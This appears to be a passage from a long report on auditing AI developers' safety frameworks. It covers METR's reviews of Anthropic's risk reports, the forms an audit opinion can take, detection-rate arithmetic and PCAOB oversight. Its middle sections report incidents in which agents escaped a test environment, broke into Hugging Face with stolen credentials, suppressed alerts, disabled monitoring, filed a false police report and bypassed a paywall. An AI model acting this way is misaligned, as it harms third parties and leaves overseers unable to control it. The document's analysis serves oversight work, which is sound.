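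An auditor without specialist knowledge would miss evidence that is accurate but proves little. A specialist would ask whether the conclusion would still follow without it. METR has done this kind of review for Anthropic, and its *Updates* page lists five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. They assess the company's arguments about risk, so they relate more closely to this promise than to the other three.

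The first two reviews concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR (2025), Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR agreed. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. Anthropic revised its report during the second review, and METR (2026) published an assessment of each version.

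#### A right conclusion with poor evidence

An auditor can learn most from the May 2026 review. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic's report did not adequately support it.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, in which it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. It added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also argued that AI could substantially speed up AI research, and so add to the danger, well before fully automating it.

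An accountant could easily have found the missing answer by comparing the survey forms with the totals. To raise the other objections, an auditor would have to know how such surveys have misled people before and how a research speedup could become dangerous.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Larkfield's committee may likewise be right that the risk is low but have had poor grounds for saying so when it voted, so the auditor's opinion should assess the conclusion and the grounds for it separately.

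#### The autumn reviews

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. They describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on the blog thezvi, summarizes a METR review, apparently this one, as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

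The latest review, from November 5, involved far more work than the earlier ones. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a compliance audit, this disagreement could change which safeguards the developer was required to have.

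The research behind this review also illustrates why METR had been wary of surveys. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The models had been improving at only about twice their earlier rate, though the two figures need not match. An accountant could confirm that employees gave this answer but would not know how much to conclude from it.

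Specialists may not settle the matter either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to put it together. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that "this makes it harder for others to check METR's work", in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason is serious, but the redactions prevent another expert outside the company from repeating the analysis.

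### Where hired help changes the result

Suppose that Larkfield's accountants finish their work alone, and then a specialist spends a few weeks on the same promises.

| Promise | What the accountants can conclude alone | What changes with a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| The committee approved every release | Larkfield complied for all the releases it recorded | The June settings change becomes an exception |
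| Tests drew out full capability | The tests took place, and the scores match the logs | The result depends on how Larkfield scored cheating, so the pass no longer stands |
| Safeguards resist determined misuse | The classifier was on and screened every request | An automated attack gets through, and the promise is broken |
| Remaining risk is acceptable | The committee considered the risk and accepted it | The argument has gaps, but there is still no limit to judge it against |

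The accountants' conclusions are reliable because each concerns a fault that any careful person would recognise, such as a missing signature, a wrong date or a total that does not add up. But if they treated these findings as proof that the broader promise was kept, they would wrongly record a pass for the second and third promises.

Before choosing its sample, the firm can hire a specialist to list the faults that matter in a form accountants can check, rather than have one review every record. For example, accountants could answer yes or no to "Does the report give the result under each way of scoring cheating?" If such a list raised the share of faults the accountants recognise from a quarter to a half, they would need to sample 119 records instead of 239.

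The firm can also measure that share. A specialist could put one fault into each of 20 copied test reports, mix them with sound ones and count how many faults the accountants find. If they find five, the firm should expect them to recognise about one fault in four, though 20 is a small sample. The specialist should include several kinds of fault, because the accountants may find all of one kind and none of another.

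The specialist should spend most of their time reading transcripts of a few important tests and attacking the safeguards, because no checklist can replace experience in these tasks. For the fourth promise, the firm should report that it could not reach a conclusion because Larkfield never set a limit, and should include the specialist's criticisms of the argument.

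## Reporting the result and checking the auditor's work

Larkfield's audit firm now has findings on four promises and must turn them into an opinion that outsiders can use.

### Four forms of opinion

Under ISAE 3000, the form of the opinion depends on what went wrong and whether the problem is "pervasive". A problem is pervasive if it affects much of the framework or is fundamental to what readers need to know.

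| | Confined to one part | Pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a material breach | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | No opinion (a "disclaimer") |

If the auditor has enough evidence and finds no material breach, it gives a clean opinion, which states that the developer complied in all material respects. The developer may still have committed minor breaches. In an audit of company accounts, the auditor can set a sum of money below which errors rarely matter. Breaches of a safety framework have no common unit like money, and one untested model could matter more than 50 late signatures, so the report should explain what the auditor treated as material.

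A qualified opinion contains an exception. For example, Larkfield complied, except that in June an engineer gave a model much more time per task without the committee's approval. Readers can still rely on the rest of the opinion.

An adverse opinion means the developer did not follow its framework, taken as a whole. One broken promise can be enough for an adverse opinion if it is as central as the promise that safeguards resist misuse.

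Readers learn almost nothing about the developer's conduct from a disclaimer. A developer that expects an adverse opinion might therefore have a motive to withhold the logs and get a disclaimer instead. It gains nothing by withholding them if the auditor treats unjustified withholding as evidence of a breach, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

Larkfield's accountants, working alone, would probably give a clean opinion on the first three promises and no conclusion on the fourth. With a specialist on the team, they would probably give an adverse opinion on the same conduct, because an automated attack got through the safeguards.

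Illinois will not require any of these four forms. Under its "substantially complied" test, a report that finds compliance despite a serious deviation is roughly a qualified opinion. The General Assembly made no provision for an auditor who cannot reach a conclusion.

### What the report has to disclose

Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state its scope, what it excludes and why, the level of assurance, the auditor's reservations, the reasoning behind each conclusion, and its recommendations. Another auditor with the full report and the same access should be able to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions. Desai also proposes that auditors disclose relevant business relationships before the work begins.

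The same heading can contain a useful statement or an empty one, as these invented examples from Larkfield's report show.

| Subject | Uninformative | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | "Larkfield's safety framework" | The version in force on each date, with Larkfield's written interpretation of every disputed term |
| Scope and exclusions | "Larkfield's frontier models" | A list of every model Larkfield trained or released that year, with a reason for each one left out |
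| Access refused | No mention | "Larkfield withheld transcripts of 12 test runs, so we reached no conclusion on those tests" |
| Expertise | "A team of experienced professionals" | Who judged the capability tests and safeguards, and which models they had tested before |
| Payment | "We are independent of Larkfield" | The fee, who paid it, and the firm's other business with Larkfield |
| Redactions | Blacked-out passages | The subject of each passage, the reason for removing it, and whether it affects a conclusion |

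The redaction entry matters because an auditor may not control what goes in it. In their summer work at OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what the company had redacted.

Illinois will require some of this information, but its list of required contents does not include the firm's other business with the developer, the fee, the level of assurance or refused requests. The audit contract should give the auditor the right to report all four.

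Most people will read only the summary, which the developer publishes. The Illinois section on audits does not require the auditor to approve that summary. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor attest that it is fair. This would take very little work and make it much harder for the developer to publish a misleading summary.

They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. If Larkfield replaces its classifier in March, nobody should still cite the January finding about the old one.

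### The arithmetic of a clean report

Suppose that 30 of 100 companies have a serious breach of their frameworks. An auditor who finds 30% of breaches and raises no false alarms will catch nine of these companies and miss 21. The auditor will give clean reports to those 21 and to the 70 companies without a breach, so a company with a clean report still has a 23% chance (21 of 91) of being in breach.

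An auditor who finds 80% of breaches misses only six. Six of the resulting 76 clean reports are wrong, or 8%.

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody appears to have measured either of them for safety frameworks. In general, if a share b of companies is in breach and the auditor finds a share d of breaches, the chance that a company with a clean report is in breach is b(1 − d) / (1 − bd).

| Share of companies in breach | Chance of a breach after a clean report, if the auditor finds 30% | Chance if the auditor finds 80% |
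|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 2% |
| 30% | 23% | 8% |
| 60% | 51% | 23% |

A reader who does not know the auditor's detection rate cannot tell which column applies. If 30% of companies are in breach, the risk after a clean report could be anywhere from zero to 30%. A reader who thinks detection rates of 30% and 80% are equally likely should use the average, 55%, which gives a risk of 16%, but this figure is no more reliable than that assumption. Without a reason to think the auditor would have found a breach, the reader should lower their estimate of the risk only a little.

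An audit firm can supply such a reason by publishing what share of the faults planted in reports its staff found. If they found five out of 20, a reader could put 25% into the formula and get 24%.

The detection rate also differs between commitments, so the auditor should give a separate conclusion on each main commitment as well as an overall opinion.

Real auditors also raise false alarms. If the weaker auditor wrongly reports a breach at 10% of the 70 compliant companies, it produces seven false findings alongside its nine correct ones. Only 56% of the breaches it reports would then be real, which is a good reason to let the developer respond to a draft and to publish any objection that remains.

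### Judging a published report

A reader without technical training can check most of the following in an hour:

1. Is there an opinion, or only a list of what the auditor did?
2. Which versions of the framework and which months does it cover, and has the developer released a more capable model since?
3. Does the list of models include those that only staff use?
4. Who judged the capability tests and safeguards, and had they done such work before?
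5. What did the auditor ask for and not get?
6. Does the report contain anything that the developer had not already published?
7. Does the developer's summary include the worst finding?

The sixth question identifies the most common kind of empty report, which restates company documents as findings. An auditor could copy "Larkfield has a process for testing models before release" from Larkfield's framework, but would have to compare the dates to write "We compared test and release dates for 40 models, and two launched before testing finished."

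Vague verbs are another warning sign. If the auditor "reviewed" policies and "discussed" safeguards but gives no sample sizes, dates or exceptions, the work may have consisted of a few meetings. The conclusion can also be broader than the work supports, for example if the auditor checked only approvals but gives an opinion on the whole framework. Desai adds that an auditor's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the auditor helped design the controls it is reviewing.

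A report with no exceptions should make a reader curious. The developer may have kept all its commitments, but a large company that makes dozens of them will usually have missed a deadline somewhere.

### How the PCAOB inspects financial auditors

People who rely on company accounts can't observe an auditor's detection rate either. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It inspects every year the firms with at least 100 such clients, and those with fewer at least every three years.

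Inspectors examine a selection of finished audits, mostly ones they consider risky. Their most serious finding is a "Part I.A deficiency", which means the audit firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence. The company's accounts may still be right, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency.

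| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Results elsewhere are worse. The PCAOB put the rate across all the firms it inspected at 39% in 2024. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

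These figures show how often auditors lacked enough evidence, not how many errors in the accounts they missed, so they should not be used as detection rates in the formula for clean reports. Still, these firms have detailed standards and long experience, and they know that inspectors may look at their files. A firm auditing its first safety framework has none of these advantages, so it would be surprising if it did better.

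#### Whether the latest results are too good

EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests instead that the inspector has become more lenient. The post calculates that the Big Four's improvement from 2024 to 2025 had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of arising from random variation, and that if earlier trends had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17% rather than 8%.

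Since the change of administration in 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The 2024 reports on the Big Four all carried the same date, while the dates of the 2025 reports spanned nine weeks. The post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings, but describes this as speculation about a confidential process.

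The calculation rules out luck, but the result could still reflect better audits, softer inspections or the selection of easier audits for inspection. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, says in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that results may not be comparable from year to year because inspectors examine only selected audits, a caution that applies equally to good and bad results.

Outsiders also see only part of what inspectors find. The PCAOB must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months, according to its report on KPMG (PCAOB, 2026). In March it published more of an earlier report because a firm had missed that deadline (PCAOB, 2026). The rule gives firms a strong reason to fix problems quickly, but a client choosing an auditor may not know about its current weaknesses.

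### Which checks exist for frontier AI

The PCAOB inspects audits of listed companies and brokers. It would not inspect a Big Four firm's audit of a safety framework, and no other body has that job.

| Check on the auditor | Audits of listed US companies | Audits of safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before starting work | Firms register with the PCAOB | Not required in Illinois; voluntary certification due in California by 2028; federal licences proposed for adequacy assessors |
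| Inspection of finished audits | PCAOB | Proposed |
| A second team repeats the work | Inspectors re-examine selected parts | Proposed |
| Comparison with later events | A company's corrected accounts can expose an error the auditor missed | Proposed as a ground for revoking a federal licence |

#### Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006

The nearest existing standard for auditors' competence in AI is ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025. It applies to firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, and adds to the general rules for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1. According to ISO (2025), accreditation bodies also use it to assess those certifiers.

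The standard's contents list (ISO, 2025) includes general and specific technical competence, proof of knowledge and experience, outside technical experts, conflicts of interest, and how long an audit should take. The rules on audit time are useful because a firm competing on price has a reason to send fewer people for fewer days. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links the specific competence criteria to the certification market being new.

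If a firm is accredited under ISO/IEC 42006, an outsider has examined its competence and impartiality. But that competence concerns how companies manage AI of every kind, including a bank's loan software, so accreditation is weak evidence that the firm can judge whether a test drew out a model's ability to help make a pathogen. ISO/IEC 42006 also does not bind the firm during a framework audit, because such an audit is not an ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

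Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for specialties. A developer would learn much more about an auditor from an endorsement in biology or model security than from a general certificate. California's new registry of AI auditors could eventually include this information.

#### A second team

Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could have another auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It could also measure how often auditors who see the same evidence reach the same conclusion. Engineers in Gujarat did something similar when they re-measured pollution, but they could compare physical readings.

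Suppose a second auditor re-examines all the companies that received clean reports in the earlier example. If it also finds 30% of breaches, and its misses are unrelated to the first auditor's, it will find about six of the 21 remaining breaches. The chance that a company is in breach is then about 17% after two clean reports, compared with 23% after one. If both auditors miss the same kinds of fault, the second finds nothing and the risk stays at 23%. A second accounting firm is therefore a poor check on the first firm's view of a capability test, and a specialist would be a better one.

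Repeating the work also requires good records. The Illinois law entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to review documents on the developer's premises. Under these rules, an auditor may leave with little to show a second team. The auditor should at least keep an index of every record it saw, with dates and version numbers, and the contract should require the developer to preserve the originals. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, similarly argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time of the events.

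METR and the UK's AI Security Institute have re-checked some of the developers' work, and an oversight body could use the same methods to check auditors' work.

#### Later incidents

If a serious failure comes to light after a clean opinion, someone should ask whether the auditor could have found its cause. One failure proves little about an auditor, because even good auditors miss things. Checking the auditor's opinions against many smaller incidents, such as classifiers that were not running or releases that skipped a test, would be a better way to judge the auditor's accuracy than waiting for a catastrophe.

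Illinois will collect some of this information because developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. But those reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the yearly summary that the state must publish from January 2029 will contain only anonymous, combined figures. Officials, but not outsiders, could therefore compare a developer's incidents with its audit reports. Any of the auditor's working papers that the state obtains are also exempt from public-records requests.

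Under the FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessors could lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to fall short, or if new technology made their methods obsolete. Expert panels would advise on revoking licences (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Congress's audit office would report every year on the assessors' independence (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). These checks would not apply to the firms that do compliance audits, because those firms would not be licensed.

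#### A body to audit the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an equivalent of the PCAOB for AI. It would be a nonprofit, so that it could compete for technical staff by paying more than a government agency, but a government would have final approval of its standards. It could accredit auditors, inspect their work, fine them and withdraw their accreditation. Until such a body exists, they recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public reports, at least quarterly, on the quality of audits.

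The recent changes at the PCAOB show one weakness in this plan. A government that can approve an inspector's standards or control its budget may be able to make the inspector more lenient. Brundage and colleagues would reduce this risk by letting several governments appoint and remove board members, using varied sources of funding, and giving many board seats to people from outside the AI and audit industries. Getting several governments to agree could take years, though, and Illinois's first audits begin in 2028. In the meantime, a developer could voluntarily pay a second team to repeat part of its audit and publish any disagreement.

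### Whether audits give false comfort

Critics of auditing worry that it makes people less careful. A customer who sees "independently audited" may stop asking questions, and a regulator may turn its attention elsewhere. Desai, whose firm sells audits, warns that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. In the earlier example, a reader who takes a clean report as proof treats a 23% risk as zero. That reader could be worse off than someone with no report, who would have assumed a 30% risk and taken precautions.

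A limited audit is still useful if its report describes the limits. A 23% risk of a breach after a clean report is lower than 30%, and the findings about approvals may be much more reliable than that. The audit can also deter breaches. If staff know that someone will match every release to an approval, they are more likely to get the approval. Suppose that the prospect of an audit reduces the share of companies in breach from 30% to 20%. A clean report from the weaker auditor would then leave a risk of 15%, and most of the reduction from 30% would come from deterrence.

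But deterrence works only for breaches the developer thinks the auditor will notice. A developer that expects a team of accountants has a good reason to tidy its approvals but no new reason to improve its capability tests, and it might even move staff from testing to paperwork. So the reply is convincing for records and controls, but the objection is stronger for capability tests and safeguards. If accountants have checked only approvals and records, an opinion limited to those subjects gives little false comfort, but a clean opinion on the whole framework could give a lot.

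## Whether self-written plans without legal force can prevent serious harm

A developer can keep every promise in its safety framework and still release a model that causes a disaster. It may have promised too little, or prepared for a different danger. An auditor who checks only whether the developer kept its promises would report neither problem.

### Three conditions for preventing harm

Consider one way in which a model could cause severe harm. A framework prevents that harm if it covers the danger, if its measures are strong enough, and if the developer carries them out in time. The chance that all three hold is

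P = c × s × f

where c is the chance that the framework covers the danger, s is the chance that its measures are sufficient if it does, and f is the chance that the developer then follows them in time. With c = 0.8, s = 0.6 and f = 0.9, P is 0.43. If the developer complied perfectly, P would rise only to 0.48. The figures are invented, but whatever the true ones are, compliance alone can't raise P above c × s.

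| Change | c | s | f | Chance of preventing the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 43% |
| Perfect compliance | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 48% |
| The framework covers every danger | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 54% |
| Much stronger measures | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 65% |
| Perfect compliance with weaker promises | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 40% |

A compliance audit directly affects only f, because the auditor takes the developer's list of dangers and its promised measures as given. The audit helps most where compliance is poor. If f were 0.3, P would be 14%, and perfect compliance would more than triple it. Nobody outside the companies knows how well they comply now, so the potential gain is unknown.

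An audit could make things worse if the developer responds by promising less, as in the last row. In this example, a fall in s from 0.6 to 0.54 is enough to cancel the benefit of perfect compliance.

An auditor who discovers in January that a safeguard was off the previous spring can't prevent any harm that resulted. A yearly audit reduces harm during the year it covers only if staff behave better because they expect the audit.

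### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, when all the leading developers had frameworks in force, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California later sued OpenAI over the attack. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only days later, when Hugging Face told the company.

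#### Whether OpenAI's framework covered the attack

OpenAI's framework applied to the break-in only in part. OpenAI tracks cyberattacks as a danger, but the framework is meant to prevent harm on a far larger scale than the break-in caused. Its safeguards for the High threshold mainly concern release and large-scale internal use. Critics and OpenAI disagreed over whether the unreleased model had reached the Critical threshold, which requires safeguards during development as well.

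The measures were clearly insufficient. The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with models. This can be justified, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But without those safeguards, the developer depends entirely on isolating and monitoring the model, both of which failed at OpenAI.

#### Whether an audit could have caught the problem

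An accountant might have caught some of the problems at OpenAI. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. If those signs appeared in monitoring logs, an accountant could have sampled the alerts and checked whether anyone had followed them up. However, someone would have had to attack the test environment to find the hole in it. METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring soon after the attack, so outside specialists might well have found problems beforehand.

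The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If so, compliance failed as well as the safeguards. But an audit limited to the published framework might not cover those policies. To check compliance with them, the auditor would have to adopt them as controls, for example by treating the company's rules on isolating test environments as the detailed version of a general promise about safeguards.

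OpenAI has told California's Attorney General that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that this is the company's own count and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An accountant could use a list of those incidents to find out when each one began, who noticed it and how quickly, and what the company changed afterwards. If outsiders noticed many of them first, the company's monitoring was poor, whatever its procedures required.

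A log with no alerts would prove little. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Accountants face a similar problem when managers override their own company's controls. They look for records that the manager could not have changed, and an auditor of AI agents should do the same with records the agents could not have changed.

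#### Incidents at other developers

Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with four incidents besides the July attack. OpenAI's agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government healthcare database. An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report about an unsolved murder, and Claude bypassed a paywall to get vote count data from the State of Georgia.

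None of these was the kind of catastrophe the frameworks are written to prevent. An auditor could know about the false police report and still correctly conclude that Anthropic had kept its promises on catastrophic risk. But the incident would still be a reason to test Anthropic's supervision of its agents more closely, because the same weakness could matter much more in a more capable model.

The complaint cites reports that several companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of such events. Google and Meta are defendants, but none of the four incidents involved their models, so we can't judge from those incidents how well their frameworks worked.

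#### Why three years without a catastrophe prove little

The absence of an AI catastrophe since the first framework took effect in September 2023 is weak evidence that the frameworks work. If catastrophes occur at a constant average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in three years is e^(−3r), which falls to 5% when r is 1. Three years without a catastrophe therefore give reasonable grounds for rejecting only rates of about one a year or more, which hardly anyone has predicted. This record is even weaker evidence about future models, which will be more capable.

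### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's conduct after the attack is the best evidence in favour of the plans. It gave only a small group access to GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities and gave the public a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. In August it paused some training for two weeks, and in late September it announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal tests.

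The framework probably had its greatest influence on the limits OpenAI placed on Astra. OpenAI had decided in April 2025 that a model at the Critical threshold would need special safeguards, and before beginning the release it announced that Astra had reached that threshold. Without a threshold, staff who wanted to restrict a valuable product would have had to argue for restrictions without an earlier commitment to cite.

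The training pauses look more like reactions to events. The August pause followed the Hugging Face attack, and the September one came after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access.

OpenAI was also under heavy pressure by then. In August, Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency and accountability (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California had opened a formal investigation, and it served a subpoena on September 29 (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The subpoena came too late to have caused the pauses, but OpenAI already knew about the investigation.

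Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each influence contributed. An auditor could learn a lot from the minutes of the meetings where executives made these decisions. The framework probably mattered if the minutes cite one of its clauses and predate the public criticism, and probably didn't if it is first mentioned in the press release.

Public pressure works only on harm that outsiders can see. Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it, but the public didn't know about most of the other losses of control when they happened. A company that acts only under pressure might have done nothing about them.

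### The argument that the frameworks fail even if followed

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, made a much broader criticism in April 2025, more than a year before the attack. It reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about advanced AI, published the essay as its authors' own view.

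They compare AI development to walking through a minefield. A developer has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and have some protection against the ones it can't detect yet. They think the frameworks make some attempt at the first task but largely ignore the last. Google DeepMind, for instance, derives its thresholds from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. A model that can cause harm by a path nobody foresaw may never reach a threshold. This is an argument that c is lower than it looks.

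They also argue that the measures are too weak, mostly because the frameworks treat a low test score as proof that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They illustrate this confusion by adding words to the companies' sentences, such as inserting "we assess to" before "pose" where Google DeepMind writes about models that "pose risks of severe harm". If tests miss a dangerous ability 20% of the time, and safeguards start only after a test has found it, s can't be higher than 0.8 even if the safeguards are perfect.

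As a remedy, they propose that each developer publish numerical estimates of the total risk it creates and how reliable its safeguards are, along with a figure for the remaining risk it is willing to accept, and explain how it arrived at each number. None of the five frameworks did this. They say NASA often publishes both its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop.

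The authors' objections to the frameworks don't depend on their belief that extinction-level disasters from AI are very likely, which many experts reject. An auditor with much milder views could accept most of the objections. The demand for numerical estimates is more debatable. Estimates for nuclear plants cover a limited set of failures that could damage the reactor core, whereas a developer's estimate of the danger from causes nobody has thought of would be largely a guess. Publishing it would still give critics a specific figure to dispute and an auditor a limit to test against.

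Later events have partly supported the critics, who had complained that Anthropic had standards for deployment and security but none for training. The Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI was testing models internally. Although OpenAI is a different company, the danger arose in the part of AI development that the critics thought the frameworks neglected.

Some of the essay's details are now out of date. It criticised OpenAI's December 2023 framework, but OpenAI published a new version in April 2025, the month the essay appeared. Anthropic now publishes long arguments about how much risk remains, and METR has reviewed several of them. This partly addresses the complaint that companies don't show their work, though Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's latest study.

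### Karnofsky's case for imperfect commitments

Holden Karnofsky had defended the frameworks in the months before that essay. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes the kind of promise they are built on: if a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must have certain safeguards in place.

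Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, conceded that such promises were often vague and poorly justified. He compared them to the first version of a software product, which a company releases early and improves as it learns. He argued that risk management in other industries took decades to mature, and that the realistic alternative to a rough plan was almost no plan. In his view, critics should therefore worry less about a lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

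Collman and his co-authors argue that the frameworks do not protect the public now, and Karnofsky argues that publishing them is the fastest way to get better ones. Both could be right. But a failed safety framework can harm people who never agreed to the risk, whereas an unfinished product usually harms only its users.

Karnofsky's own test gives a mixed result. Anthropic revises its policy often, but one revision dropped the pledge to pause, so frequent revision does not guarantee improvement. An auditor could improve the test by listing the open questions in each framework and reporting which ones the developer has since resolved, and whether each answer strengthened or weakened the promise.

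Karnofsky explained that change in the February 2026 post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had hoped that lawmakers would treat companies' voluntary practices as a "floor" for regulation if the political will to reduce AI risk was strong. If it was weak, he thought those practices might be the best anyone could get. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

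That hope partly came true. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the frameworks provided a foundation for the frontier AI laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act.

But people had also relied on the promises themselves. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another commenter replied that people should expect a completely new kind of risk management to change dramatically. That explains why Anthropic rewrote its policy, but it is also a good reason for outsiders not to rely on the next version.

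### Chemical plants and nuclear plants

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves after disasters. In 1984 a leak of toxic gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that committed its members to codes of safe and clean practice.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with those of other chemical companies. Members were improving more slowly than non-members. The programme had no explicit sanctions, and King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without them. Companies with worse records were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from the programme's reputation.

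The study measured emissions rather than rare disasters, so it can't show whether Responsible Care prevented another Bhopal. But if member companies didn't keep up with their peers on emissions, which the government measured every year, they may well have done no better on dangers that were harder to see.

American nuclear operators had more success. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect each plant and rate it. INPO shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives but does not publish them. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argues that the system worked largely because another serious accident at any plant could have ended the whole industry.

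| | Responsible Care in its early years | INPO | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the standards | The trade association | The industry institute | Each developer |
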